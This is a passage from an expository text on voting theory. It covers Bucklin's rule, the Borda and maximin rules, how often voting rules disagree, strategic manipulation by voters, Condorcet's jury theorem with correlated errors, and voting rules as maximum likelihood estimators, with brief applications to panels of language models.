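Bucklin also violates participation, meaning that it is open to the no-show paradox. Here is a simplified version of another of Polat's examples:

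| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources | A | D | C | B |
| One source | B | D | C | A |
| New source | B | C | A | D |

Without the new source, A has two of the three first places and wins. The new source raises the number needed for a majority from two to three. A and B now have two first places each, so counting goes to a second round, where D reaches three and wins. By taking part, the new source changes the winner from its third choice to its last, which cannot happen under maximin.

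Bucklin fails consistency for a similar reason. Merging two groups also changes the threshold and can stop the counting in an earlier round. Young's theorem implies this failure, because Bucklin treats all sources and all alternatives alike but is not a scoring rule.

Clones can affect the result too. Suppose we add B′, a copy of B that every source ranks just below B, to the thirteen-source example. The five sources that had D second now have it third. No alternative has a majority in the second round, and B wins in the third with 12 sources. As under Borda's rule, a slightly worse copy can help the original by pushing its rivals down. But adding one can't make an alternative lose if a majority ranks it first, because no source's first choice changes.

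### Pairwise data and short lists

Pooled pairwise counts don't determine Bucklin's winner, so the collector needs to know which source made each comparison and have enough comparisons to work out each source's ranking. Each source must compare every pair of neighbours in its ranking, because no other comparisons can imply which of the two comes first. With ten alternatives, nine comparisons per source would be enough if the collector knew in advance which pairs were neighbours.

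No method can always find the ranking of ten alternatives with fewer than 22 pairwise comparisons, because the answers to 21 can distinguish at most 2,097,152 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. Asking about every pair takes 45 comparisons.

Knowing the structure of the preferences in advance can reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) studies how many are necessary in such cases. For example, if preferences are single-peaked along a known line, a source's least favourite alternative must be at one end. Comparing the two ends identifies it, and repeating this with the remaining alternatives ranks all ten alternatives in nine comparisons.

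Each source's comparisons must also be consistent. A source that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has not given any of the three a definite rank. The collector must ask again, discard an answer or leave the source out, and each of these could change the winner. Borda and maximin can use all three answers because they only add the answers to the pairwise table. When each annotator has judged only a few pairs in a collection of chatbot comparisons, Bucklin usually can't be used without first guessing the missing comparisons.

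Bucklin requires much less information if the collector can ask sources directly for their favourites. The top two choices of the thirteen sources are enough to establish that D wins. Borda and maximin would need more, since both also depend on how sources order their lower choices. Under Bucklin, the collector can also ask for one choice at a time and stop as soon as some alternative has a majority.

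The number of rounds needed depends on how much the sources agree. With m alternatives, the average count after k rounds is k/m times the number of sources, so some alternative must have a majority once k is more than half of m. With ten alternatives, reaching a majority can take up to six rounds, or five if the number of sources is odd. If thirteen sources each name three favourites from a list of twenty, the average alternative appears on about two lists, and one will reach a majority of seven only if the sources agree a good deal.

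Short lists can also be more work for the sources than pairwise comparisons. Someone choosing a favourite from twenty long chatbot answers has to read all twenty, while comparing a pair requires reading only two. Asking for the top few makes most sense when the sources already know the alternatives, as a hiring committee does after its interviews.

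## How often the rules disagree and how easily they are manipulated

The thirteen-source profile is artificial, so it gives little idea of how often the choice of rule changes the winner in practice. That depends mostly on how similar the sources' rankings are and how many alternatives they cover.

### Simulated elections

Plassmann and Tideman (2014), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, simulated elections under fourteen rules. In their model, voters and candidates are points in space, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. They chose the model's settings so that the simulated rankings would be distributed like those in real elections and surveys. They ran a million elections for each of sixteen electorate sizes, from 10 voters to 1,000,001.

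They counted how often each rule fails to elect a Condorcet winner. Maximin never fails, so a rule disagrees with maximin whenever it does. With a million voters, plurality fails in 4.5% of elections and Borda in 2.6%. Bucklin fails in about 10% of elections with 100 or more voters, more often than plurality, even though it uses more of each ranking. With three candidates and no outright majority, Bucklin elects the same candidate as veto, which fails in 13.7% of elections with a million voters. Borda fails in only about 4% of elections with 101 voters, and less often in larger ones, so Borda and Bucklin must elect different winners in at least about 6% of these elections.

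More serious failures are much rarer. Plurality and Bucklin each elect a Condorcet loser about once in 350 elections with 100 or more voters. Under Borda, a candidate whom a majority ranks first loses in about 2% of elections with 11 voters, but in no more than 0.04% of elections with at least 1,000 voters.

Plassmann and Tideman argue that how often a rule produces paradoxes matters more than which ones it can produce. They therefore favour Duncan Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. However, their figures cover only elections with three candidates, and several of maximin's worst failures can occur only with at least four.

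### Why random rankings exaggerate disagreement

Many older simulations use random rankings (impartial culture). Plassmann and Tideman compare their results with a 1984 simulation of this kind by Merrill. The table gives the percentage of three-candidate elections in which each rule misses a Condorcet winner:

| | Random rankings, 25 voters | Realistic model, 21 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 20.9% | 9.2% |
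| Borda | 9.2% | 5.6% |

Random rankings exaggerate both disagreement between the rules and cycles because they keep every contest close to a tie. With 1,000 sources, the typical pairwise split is about 516 to 484, and the alternatives have nearly equal numbers of first places and nearly equal Borda scores. Small chance differences then decide the winner, and an alternative that leads in first places may not lead in Borda scores.

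The rules still disagree when there are more sources. With 100,000 sources, the typical split is about 50,160 to 49,840, which is even closer in percentage terms. But if 55% of a population prefers x to y, a sample of 1,000 people will usually split somewhere near 550 to 450. When one alternative leads all its rivals by that much, most rules will elect it.

Another common assumption is that every possible tally of rankings is equally likely. This allows for some lopsided elections, but with many voters it still gives a failure rate of 11.9% for plurality, compared with 4.5% in the realistic model, and 8.9% for Borda, compared with 2.6%. It overstates Borda's failure rate by a larger factor than plurality's.

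### Real rankings

Even on real data, the rules disagree more often when there are more alternatives and fewer sources. For *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 elections from each of their data sets, with 15 alternatives and 30 sources in every election.

When there was a Condorcet winner, plurality and Borda each elected it 88% of the time. Boehmer and Schaar found it slightly surprising that Borda did no better, since it uses much more of each ranking. The rates varied widely between data sets. In weekly boxing rankings, where the sources nearly agree, every rule they tested elected the Condorcet winner at least 95% of the time. Plurality did so only 46% of the time in the city rankings, and Borda's lowest rate was 77%, in Formula 1 results.

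Plurality and Borda chose the same winner in 74% of elections, the lowest agreement between any two of the rules tested. When no Condorcet winner existed, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules except instant runoff and a two-round version of plurality. The rules thus agree mainly because most elections have a Condorcet winner and most rules usually elect it.

Boehmer and Schaar did not test maximin, but their figures limit how often it could disagree with Borda. About 86% of their elections had a Condorcet winner, which maximin always elects. Borda failed to elect that candidate in 12% of those elections, so the two rules must differ in roughly 10% of all their elections. Even if the rules also differed in every election without a Condorcet winner, the total would be only about 24%.

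The rules agreed less about the full ranking than about the winner. Of the six methods, only Kemeny, Borda and Copeland gave rankings with an average correlation above 0.5. Plurality could not rank most of the 15 alternatives reliably, because 30 first-place votes gave them an average of only two each.

Scottish local elections, in which voters rank candidates for several council seats, show a similar pattern. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) applies five rules to the 2022 ballots from a ward in Renfrewshire. All five rank the same candidate first, but they disagree about second place. Borda and 2-approval give it to one candidate, 3-approval gives it to another, and plurality and the single transferable vote (the rule Scotland uses) give it to a third. The choice among these rules could therefore affect who wins the second seat, but not who would win if there were only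 one.

Across all the Scottish elections, Borda most often scored highest of the five rules, both for respecting voters' pairwise preferences and for keeping its ranking stable when candidates are removed. However, the comparison did not include a rule like ranked pairs, which never contradicts a majority when the majorities already form a ranking.

### Choosing a rule by consistency

If the rules disagree on a particular set of rankings, one might let the data decide between them. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose choosing the rule whose result would change least if one collected the rankings again from similar sources. Since there is usually only one set of rankings, they simulate a second:

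1. Split the sources at random into two groups.
2. Apply each rule to both groups, and measure the Kendall tau distance between the two resulting rankings. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half a disagreement, so a rule can't do well by declaring everything tied.
3. Repeat this with new splits, and pick the rule with the smallest average distance.

The method is called Aggregation by Consistency. In one example, equal numbers of sources have the rankings A B C, A C B and B C A. Each alternative comes last equally often, so if A has fewer last places than B in one half, it must have more in the other. Veto therefore always ranks the alternatives in opposite orders in the two halves, unless they tie. Plurality does better because C has no first places, so neither half ever ranks it above A or B. The method therefore chooses plurality over veto, which makes sense because the first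 places in this profile carry more information than the last places.

Berker and colleagues tried the method on several kinds of real data. In one dataset, 136 reviewers had scored proposals for telescope time, and 119 of the proposals had six to eight scores each. When they split each proposal's scores in half, ranking the proposals by average score ordered 36.4% of pairs differently in the two halves. The median gave 37.1%, the highest score 40.9%, and the lowest score 44.4%. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 50%. Using only the highest or lowest score is clearly worse, but the average and the median differ by just 0.7 percentage points, which is tiny next to the disagreement between halves under either. A committee with data like this would probably gain more from adding reviewers than from debating whether to use the average or the median.

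They also used rankings of proposals for the ALMA radio telescope in Chile. In each of two rounds, more than 1,600 reviewers ranked ten proposals each, and ten reviewers ranked each proposal. Borda was about as consistent as the best scoring rule that a computer search could find. Plurality and veto did worse, which is unsurprising because a proposal received only one first place on average. Kemeny's rule also did notably worse than Borda, although the computer had only 15 minutes per split and may not have found the best Kemeny ranking.

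In 21 of 25 American elections held under instant runoff, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves of the ballots, but not always the same rule. In Formula 1, the points systems used since 2003 were more consistent than Borda. The most consistent rule therefore differs between data sets, as Berker and colleagues expected, because they doubt that any one rule suits every setting.

However, agreement between halves is a limited test. If most sources share a misconception, both halves will contain it, and the rule that reproduces it most reliably will score best. In simulations with a known true ranking, the more consistent rules were also more accurate, but that relationship depends on errors being independent, as they were here.

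The test also ignores whether a rule's answer is fair. Suppose 20,000 sources have these rankings:

| Share of sources | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 32% | B | C | A |
| 28% | C | B | A |

Plurality will almost certainly return A B C from both halves, and Borda will return B C A from both, so each is perfectly consistent, even though plurality's winner loses to both rivals by 60 to 40. With enough sources, any rule that does not produce a near-tie will return the same ranking from both halves, so the test does not help choose between such rules. With very few sources, the halves may be too small to show which rule is best for the whole panel. Splitting a panel of five might leave two sources in one half and three in the other, and the rule that is most consistent with two or three may not be the best for five.

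A method that uses the data to choose the rule can also rank an alternative lower after some sources move it up, because the method may switch to a different rule. Berker and colleagues prove that this is possible for any such method that treats all sources alike and treats top and bottom places symmetrically, though they found it rare in practice. They also show that if every rule on the list elects Condorcet winners, the method will too. It is therefore sensible to decide first which properties are essential, and then use consistency to choose between the rules that have them.

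### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

So far the sources have ranked the alternatives honestly. A source manipulates a rule if it submits a false ranking and gets a result it prefers to the one its true ranking would have produced. With two alternatives and majority voting, this never works, because voting for the alternative the source likes less can only help that alternative win.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that accept every combination of rankings of three or more alternatives, always pick a single winner, and elect an alternative that every source ranks first. They proved that unless such a rule always elects one dictator's favourite, there is some profile in which a source can gain by submitting a false ranking. Later work extends the result to rules that allow ties.

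All four rules are easy to manipulate in the thirteen-source example, though each requires a different kind of lie:

| Rule | Honest winner | Who changes | New ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | both sources with C D B A | B C D A | B wins |
| Borda | B | three of the four with A C B D | A C D B | C wins |
| Maximin | C | the one with A B C D | A B D C | A, B and C tie |
| Bucklin | D | two of the four with A C B D | B A C D | B wins |

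The Borda case is an example of burying, ranking a strong rival lower than one honestly would. With honest rankings, B leads C by 23 points to 21. The four sources whose honest ranking is A C B D can't make A win by burying B, but they prefer C to B. If three of them falsely rank B below D, B drops to 20 points and D rises to 19, so C wins with 21.

Burying is risky because other sources can do it too. The five sources with the ranking B D C A may respond by moving C below A. C then drops to 16 points and A rises to 23, so A wins even though it is the Condorcet loser and the last choice of all five. If only one of the five had changed its ranking, B and C would have tied at 20. Borda knew about the problem and said he intended his method only for honest men.

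In the plurality and Bucklin cases, sources instead misreport their first choice. Under plurality, both sources with the ranking C D B A move C out of first place to stop A, their last choice, from winning. Under Bucklin, two sources that prefer B to D put B first, which gives B seven first places and ends the count before D's second places are counted.

Under maximin, a single source can manipulate the result by lying. If the source with the ranking A B C D moves C below D, C loses to D by 7 to 6, and A, B and C tie with maximin scores of 6. This source prefers both A and B to C, so it gains from any tie-break that gives A or B a chance of winning.

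### How hard it is to compute a manipulation

No reasonable rule is immune to manipulation, so researchers have asked whether a successful lie might be too hard to find. Under any of the four rules, a single source that knows everyone else's ranking can easily find one if one exists. To make C win under Borda, for example, the source ranks C first and then fills each remaining place with an alternative whose score would stay below C's. If no alternative fits a place, no ranking will make C win.

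Manipulation can be computationally harder for a coalition than for a single voter. Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018) report in *Manipulation is Harder with Incomplete Votes* that coordinating any number of manipulators is still easy under plurality and Bucklin. Under Borda and maximin it is NP-hard for two or more, because the manipulators have to divide their points or comparisons between rivals so that no rival overtakes the chosen alternative.

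Dey and colleagues also consider manipulators who know only part of each honest ranking. The manipulators might want a ranking that works for at least one way of filling in the missing parts, or one that works for every way:

| | Works for some completion | Works for every completion |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy |
| Borda | NP-hard for two or more, open for one | NP-hard for two or more, easy for one |
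| Maximin | NP-hard | NP-hard for two or more, easy for one |
| Bucklin | NP-hard | easy |

So under Bucklin, missing information makes it hard to tell whether a manipulation could succeed, but not hard to tell whether it is certain to succeed.

These results give a small group little protection against manipulation, because they describe the worst case as the number of alternatives grows, and a particular election may still be easy to manipulate. With four alternatives there are only 24 rankings, so two manipulators can quickly try all 300 possible pairs of ballots. A better reason to expect honesty in such a group is that its members rarely know how the others will vote.

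### Networks that learned to manipulate

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) measured how much a manipulator can gain without knowing the other voters' rankings. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The eight rules they tested included plurality, Borda and maximin, but not Bucklin.

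Each network was used to choose one voter's ranking while the other voters voted honestly. Its input was that voter's utility for each candidate and one kind of information about the election, such as the number of first places, the margins between candidates, or only which candidate wins each head-to-head contest. Holliday and colleagues scored the submitted ranking by the change in the voter's utility compared with honest voting, divided by the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. For example, if a voter has utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, changing the winner from the second choice to the first scores 0.4, and changing it from the second choice to the last scores −0.6.

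Borda was highly manipulable, even by networks given only the winner of each pairwise contest. Some other rules took larger networks to exploit. The two least manipulable rules overall were maximin and Split Cycle, which ignores the weakest win in each cycle. When preferences were generated by placing voters and candidates at random in a two-dimensional space, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating maximin. One likely reason is that such elections usually have a Condorcet winner, so a manipulator has to create a cycle to change the result. Black's rule was more manipulable than maximin because it falls back on Borda when there is no Condorcet winner. This somewhat weakens Plassmann and Tideman's case for Black's rule.

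The kind of information mattered too. With six candidates, giving networks each candidate's number of first places helped them manipulate plurality but almost no other rule. Exact margins helped little more than the winner of each pairwise contest, except under Borda and Black's rule. Networks given only the winner under honest voting gained almost nothing under maximin and sometimes did worse than if they had voted honestly. Under instant runoff, the same information yielded 30–40% of what a perfectly informed manipulator could gain.

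These experiments also show that computational hardness is little guarantee against manipulation. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard for even a single source to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. Networks still learned to manipulate it profitably in two of the three kinds of simulated election.

The results are a good reason to avoid Borda when a few well-informed sources have a stake in the outcome. They don't cover manipulation by several sources at once, which is when Borda did the most damage in the thirteen-source example, or large elections in which one vote almost never matters.

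Plassmann and Tideman simulated elections to estimate how often voters could gain under Bucklin by submitting a short list. With 10 voters, some voter could gain this way in more than a tenth of elections. With 100 voters, a single voter could gain in only about 1.7% of elections, but a group of voters with the same ranking could gain in more than 10%, as could such groups under Borda. These figures measure opportunities, which voters may not notice or dare to use.

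### Panels of language models

A panel of language models can answer a multiple-choice question by ranking the options and combining the rankings. Plurality, maximin and Bucklin all elect an option that a majority ranks first, so their answers can differ only when there is no such option. If 8% of a test's questions have no option that a majority ranks first, the rules' accuracies can differ by at most 8 percentage points, and by less if some of those answers are wrong under every rule.

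Borda can overrule a majority even on a panel of three. Suppose two of three models rank the options A B C D and the third ranks them B C D A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. Had the third model ranked them B A C D, A would have won by 8 points to 7. The winner depends on how far below B the third model places A. This helps if the model ranks A last because of good evidence against it. But if the model orders the options below its first choice more or less arbitrarily, that arbitrary order can overturn an answer on which the other two models agree.

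## Voting rules as estimators when sources make mistakes

If four bridge designs have a true order of strength and thirteen engineers each rank them with some error, a voting rule estimates that order. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, traces this view of voting to Condorcet and contrasts it with Arrow's, in which voting combines people's different values. Under Condorcet's view, choosing a rule is a statistical problem, because one can calculate which rule is most likely to be right after specifying how sources make mistakes.

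### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose one of two alternatives is correct, and each source independently picks it with the same probability p > 1/2. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), for odd numbers of sources, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of sources and approaches certainty.

With thirteen sources who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if at least seven of them are:

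sum of C(13, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹³⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 13 = 0.771

Here C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose which k sources are right. The majority is right 77.1% of the time with 13 sources and about 98% of the time with 101. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors if the two answers are equally likely beforehand.

These figures apply before anyone counts the votes. Once the margin d is known, the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), a formula that *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses. With p = 0.6, a 10–3 split gives 94%. A 7–6 split gives 60%, the same as asking one source, because six votes on each side cancel out. A 501–500 split also gives 60%. This supports measuring wins by margin, although a result that close among 1,001 sources would be a good reason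 to doubt that each is right 60% of the time.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five assumptions behind the theorem: sources are equally accurate, do better than chance, err independently, all vote, and choose between exactly two alternatives. Equal accuracy matters least. *More, better or different?* (2024) notes that a suitable mix of more and less accurate sources can guarantee a correct majority. For example, seven sources who are always right and six who are right 13% of the time also average 60%, and their majority is never wrong.

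The sources must do better than chance. If each of the thirteen is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 22.9% of the time, and adding more sources lowers that figure. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that we should not expect the theorem's conclusion to hold without some evidence of competence, such as extra weight for better-informed voters.

### Correlated errors

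Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because sources often read the same books or learn from the same data. Suppose each source is right 75% of the time on half of all questions and 45% of the time on the other half, which are misleading, so that it is right 60% of the time overall. A very large panel gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its majority is right about 50% of the time. The majority of a thirteen-source panel is right 67% of the time, because a panel that small still gets some of the misleading questions right.

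*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates how much error remains in a simple model of correlation. Each source's judgement has a shared part and a private part, and ρ is the fraction of the variation that is shared. As the panel grows, only the private parts average out, so the majority's accuracy approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each source's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, the limit is 69%, so thirteen independent sources are more accurate than any number of these correlated ones.

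The same paper measured correlations between open-weight language models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, correlations from the 5th to the 95th percentile would leave even a panel of unlimited size wrong on 4–18% of questions, which is 21–90% of a single model's 20% error rate. At the upper end of this range, paying for more models makes little sense.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Krishna Ladha's 1992 result that negative correlation between groups can make the majority more accurate, because one group tends to be right when another is wrong. The same survey notes that panels with identical pairwise correlations can differ greatly in accuracy, so measuring correlations between pairs of sources isn't enough to predict how accurate their majority will be.

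### The Mallows model

With more than two alternatives, one needs a model of how a source arrives at a wrong ranking. Condorcet proposed that a source compares each pair separately and gets it right with probability p. If the answers contain a cycle, the source starts again. This is equivalent to a model that Colin Mallows published in 1957, in which the probability of a ranking r, when the true ranking is t, is

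P(r given t) = φ^d(r, t) / Z

Here d(r, t) is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that r and t order differently, and φ is (1 − p)/p. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it doesn't depend on t. Each additional wrong pair multiplies the probability by φ, so a ranking becomes geometrically less likely as it gets further from the truth. If p is 0.6, φ is 2/3. With A B C as the truth, the probabilities are:

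| Ranking | Wrong pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0 | 28.4% |
| B A C or A C B | 1 | 18.9% each |
| B C A or C A B | 2 | 12.6% each |
| C B A | 3 | 8.4% |

If n sources err independently, the probability of the whole profile is the product of their separate probabilities. Multiplying powers of φ adds the exponents, so

P(profile given t) = φ^(total distance from t to all the rankings) / Zⁿ

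Since φ is less than 1, this is largest when the total distance is smallest. The maximum likelihood estimate, the truth that makes the profile most probable, is therefore Kemeny's ranking. This holds for every p between 1/2 and 1, so one can find the estimate without knowing how accurate the sources are.

The most likely ranking may still have less than a 50% chance of being correct. In the nine-source cycle used to introduce Kemeny's rule, A B C has a total distance of 10 and the runner-up, B C A, has 12. If φ is 2/3 and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, A B C is 2.25 times as likely as B C A but has a 47% chance of being correct.

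### The most likely best alternative

The alternative at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. Young (1988) points out in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet was not strictly right to think a majority winner is statistically the most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate.

In the thirteen-source profile, Kemeny's ranking puts C first, but B is more likely to be the best alternative when p is 0.6. The chance that an alternative is best is the sum of the chances of the six rankings that put it first. With equal starting odds on all 24 rankings, this comes to 43.6% for B, 41.5% for C, 12.3% for A and 2.6% for D. B, the Borda winner, is ahead because the rankings with B first are all fairly plausible, while half of those with C first put D above B, against a 10–3 majority. If p is above about 0.61, C overtakes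 B.

*Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* reports Young's general finding that the alternative most likely to be best is the Borda winner when p is close to 1/2 and the maximin winner when p is close to 1. In the Mallows model, the maximin result holds for three alternatives. With four or more, nearly all the probability falls on Kemeny's ranking when p is close to 1, and maximin may elect an alternative other than the one ranked first there.

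The same paper also allows p to be higher for alternatives that are further apart in the true ranking. This is more realistic, since an engineer is less likely to confuse the strongest bridge with the weakest than with the second strongest. The most likely ranking can then change with the exact probabilities and doesn't always start with the Condorcet winner, so the statistical argument for Condorcet winners depends on assuming that sources find every pair equally hard.

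### Which rules are maximum likelihood estimators

One can start with a voting rule and ask whether any model of errors would make it the best estimate, rather than start with a model and find the best rule. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) do this for common rules in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. They require sources to err independently and follow the same model. Without independence the question is trivial, because one can always invent a model that allows only profiles where the rule gets the right answer.

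Every positional scoring rule passes. To estimate the best alternative, let the probability of a ranking be proportional to 2ˢ, where s is the number of points that the truly best alternative gets from it. Multiplying the probabilities over all sources gives 2 to the power of that alternative's total score, so the highest scorer is the most likely to be best. With four alternatives, the models for three familiar rules look like this:

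| Rule | Best alternative ranked first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Borda | 8/15 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Veto | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |

The plurality model describes sources who sometimes recognise the best alternative and otherwise guess. The veto model describes sources who can only tell that the best alternative is probably not the worst. Borda's model is more plausible than either, since a small mistake is more likely than a large one. But in all three models, sources order the remaining alternatives at random, which an expert would not do. Conitzer and Sandholm use a similar construction to show that every scoring rule is also an estimator of the full ranking.

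A form of consistency can prove that a rule is not an estimator. If errors are independent, the probability of two groups' combined votes is the product of the probabilities of each group's votes. An outcome that makes each group's votes as probable as possible therefore does the same for the combined votes. If a rule gives the same outcome for both groups but a different one when they merge, no model of independent errors can make that rule's outcomes the best estimates.

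Maximin fails this test even with three alternatives. Suppose these are the margins in two groups:

| | A against B | B against C | C against A | Maximin elects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | +3 | +9 | +1 | A |
| Second group | −5 | −7 | −7 | A |
| Merged group | −2 | +2 | −6 | B |

A wins in each group because it has the smallest defeat. In the merged group, B beats both A and C. Kemeny's rule elects the same winners here, so it isn't an estimator of the best alternative either. This is consistent with its being an estimator of the ranking, because it ranks the two groups differently, as A B C and A C B. Maximin isn't an estimator of the ranking, because Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with four alternatives in which it ranks them A B C D in both groups but C A D B when the groups merge.

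Their example for Bucklin has seven sources:

| Group | Number of sources | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | A B C D E |
| First | 1 | B A C D E |
| Second | 2 | B D A C E |
| Second | 1 | C E A B D |
| Second | 1 | C A B D E |

In the first group, A has a majority of first places. In the second, no alternative has a majority until the third round, when all four sources have ranked A in their top three. Bucklin ranks the alternatives A B C D E in both groups. When the groups are combined, B has 5 of the 7 sources in the second round and A has 4, so B wins.

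Putting these results together gives:

| Rule | Estimator of the best alternative | Estimator of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, veto and other scoring rules | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | No | Yes |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes |
| Maximin | No | No |
| Bucklin | No | No |
| Copeland, ranked pairs | No | No |

An estimator that maximises a product of probabilities also maximises the sum of their logarithms, so it effectively lets each source give points to each possible answer and adds them up. Scoring rules give these points to alternatives, while Kemeny's rule gives them to whole rankings, which is why it can satisfy consistency for rankings and still elect Condorcet winners. *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* studies rules that score rankings in this way.

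Conitzer and Sandholm say that rules with the property are in a sense more natural when voting is meant to pool information. But the property is a weak recommendation on its own, since plurality has it only because its model assumes that sources know very little.

### How many sources a rule needs

A rule may be a good estimator even if it isn't the best one under any model. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) therefore sets a weaker requirement, that a rule's chance of returning the true ranking only has to approach certainty as the number of sources grows, and compares how many sources different rules need under the Mallows model.

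Kemeny's rule, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest sources of any rule. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of alternatives, for every rule that returns the majority ranking when one exists, including ranked pairs and Copeland. No rule can achieve slower growth. By a standard probability bound, about 340 sources with p = 0.6 are enough to recover the full order of ten alternatives with 95% certainty, and about 575 are enough for a hundred.

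Plurality does far worse, because the number of sources it needs grows exponentially with the number of alternatives, m. Under the Mallows model, each alternative is φ times as likely to be ranked first as the one above it in the true ranking. With twenty alternatives and φ at 2/3, only about one source in 4,400 ranks the second-worst alternative first, and about one in 6,600 ranks the worst first. Telling these two apart by first places takes many thousands of sources. However, this result applies to recovering the whole ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues cite work by Flavio Chierichetti and Jon Kleinberg suggesting that plurality is not far from optimal for finding a single correct alternative.

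In *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, Caragiannis and Micha (2017) prove that k-approval has the same problem for every k if all sources approve the same number of alternatives. They also show that asking each source to approve a random number of alternatives reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial. Borda's rule helps explain the improvement, because its points are the sum of the points from every k-approval rule. Drawing k from 1 to m − 1 with equal probability therefore gives each alternative an expected score proportional to its Borda score.

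Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a number of sources proportional to m² log m is enough for Borda. Borda may need fewer, but this guarantee is much weaker than the one for majority-based rules.

Bucklin also recovers the true ranking under the Mallows model if the sample is large enough. It belongs to a family of rules that rank x above y whenever, for every k, more sources place x in their top k positions than place y there. With a large enough sample, this condition holds for every pair of alternatives in which x truly ranks above y. Caragiannis and colleagues do not say how large the sample must be for Bucklin.

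How well maximin recovers a ranking depends on how one turns it into a ranking rule. Sorting by maximin score doesn't always return the majority ranking, as the thirteen-source profile showed. It does eventually recover a Mallows ranking, but slowly, because the lowest alternatives hardly ever beat the best one and so all have scores close to zero. One can avoid this by electing the maximin winner, removing it, and repeating with the rest. Any rule that elects Condorcet winners returns the majority ranking when used this way, so maximin then needs only logarithmically many sources. For the thirteen-source profile, this procedure gives C B D A.

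Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that the majority-based rules, scoring rules and Bucklin recover the true ranking under any model in which rankings with fewer wrong pairs are more likely. This gives a way to test the model. In the earlier example with 20,000 sources, plurality returns A B C and Borda returns B C A. If there were a true ranking and errors followed such a model, both rules would almost certainly have found it with so many sources. Because they disagree, at least one of those assumptions is almost certainly wrong.

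Real errors may well not fit the model a rule assumes. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) ran experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that people's mistakes can differ from what popular models predict. A rule that works under many models is therefore safer than one that is optimal under a single doubtful model.

### When sources give partial orders

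Xia and Conitzer, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders*, extend the method to sources that leave some pairs unranked. In their models, a source prefers one alternative in a pair, prefers the other, or leaves them uncompared, with probabilities that depend on the truth but not on the source's other answers. They prove that, for choosing one alternative, Borda is the only rule derived from such models that treats all alternatives alike.

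Suppose the truth specifies only that x is best. A comparison between two other alternatives then provides no evidence about x, and equal treatment requires x's comparisons with each rival to count the same. With complete rankings, the evidence for x is therefore the total number of times sources prefer it to a rival, which is its Borda score. This is compatible with Young's finding that other alternatives can be more likely than the Borda winner to be best, because in the Mallows model the truth is a full ranking, so comparisons between x's rivals also carry information.

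Missing comparisons make the scoring less symmetrical. Suppose that if x is best, each comparison involving x favours it 60% of the time and comparisons between other alternatives are 50-50. Suppose also that every pair is equally likely to be missing. A win then adds log 1.2 = 0.18 to x's score, while a loss subtracts 0.22. An alternative with ten wins and ten losses therefore scores lower than one with no comparisons, because an even record is evidence that it is not the best.

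Xia and Conitzer also show that a broad class of rules based on pairwise margins, including Kemeny's rule, can be extended to partial orders in this way. Kemeny's rule still outputs a ranking, and each available comparison counts for or against a ranking depending on how that ranking orders the pair.

### When a minority of sources is corrupt

The models so far assume that everyone tries to answer correctly. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, consider an adversary who sees all the honest rankings and then replaces up to a fraction ε of them with any rankings it chooses. They warn that maximum likelihood estimates are usually vulnerable, and that even one outlying ranking can badly distort them.

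The damage a corrupt minority can do depends on how accurate the honest sources are. If a large number of honest sources prefer x to y by 60% to 40%, and a tenth of all sources are corrupt and vote for y, x still wins by 54% to 46%. Majority voting on each pair is enough in this case, and more than a sixth of all sources would have to be corrupt to change the result. But if the honest split is only 51% to 49%, as it might be for neighbours in a long ranking, corrupting about 2% of the sources can change it.

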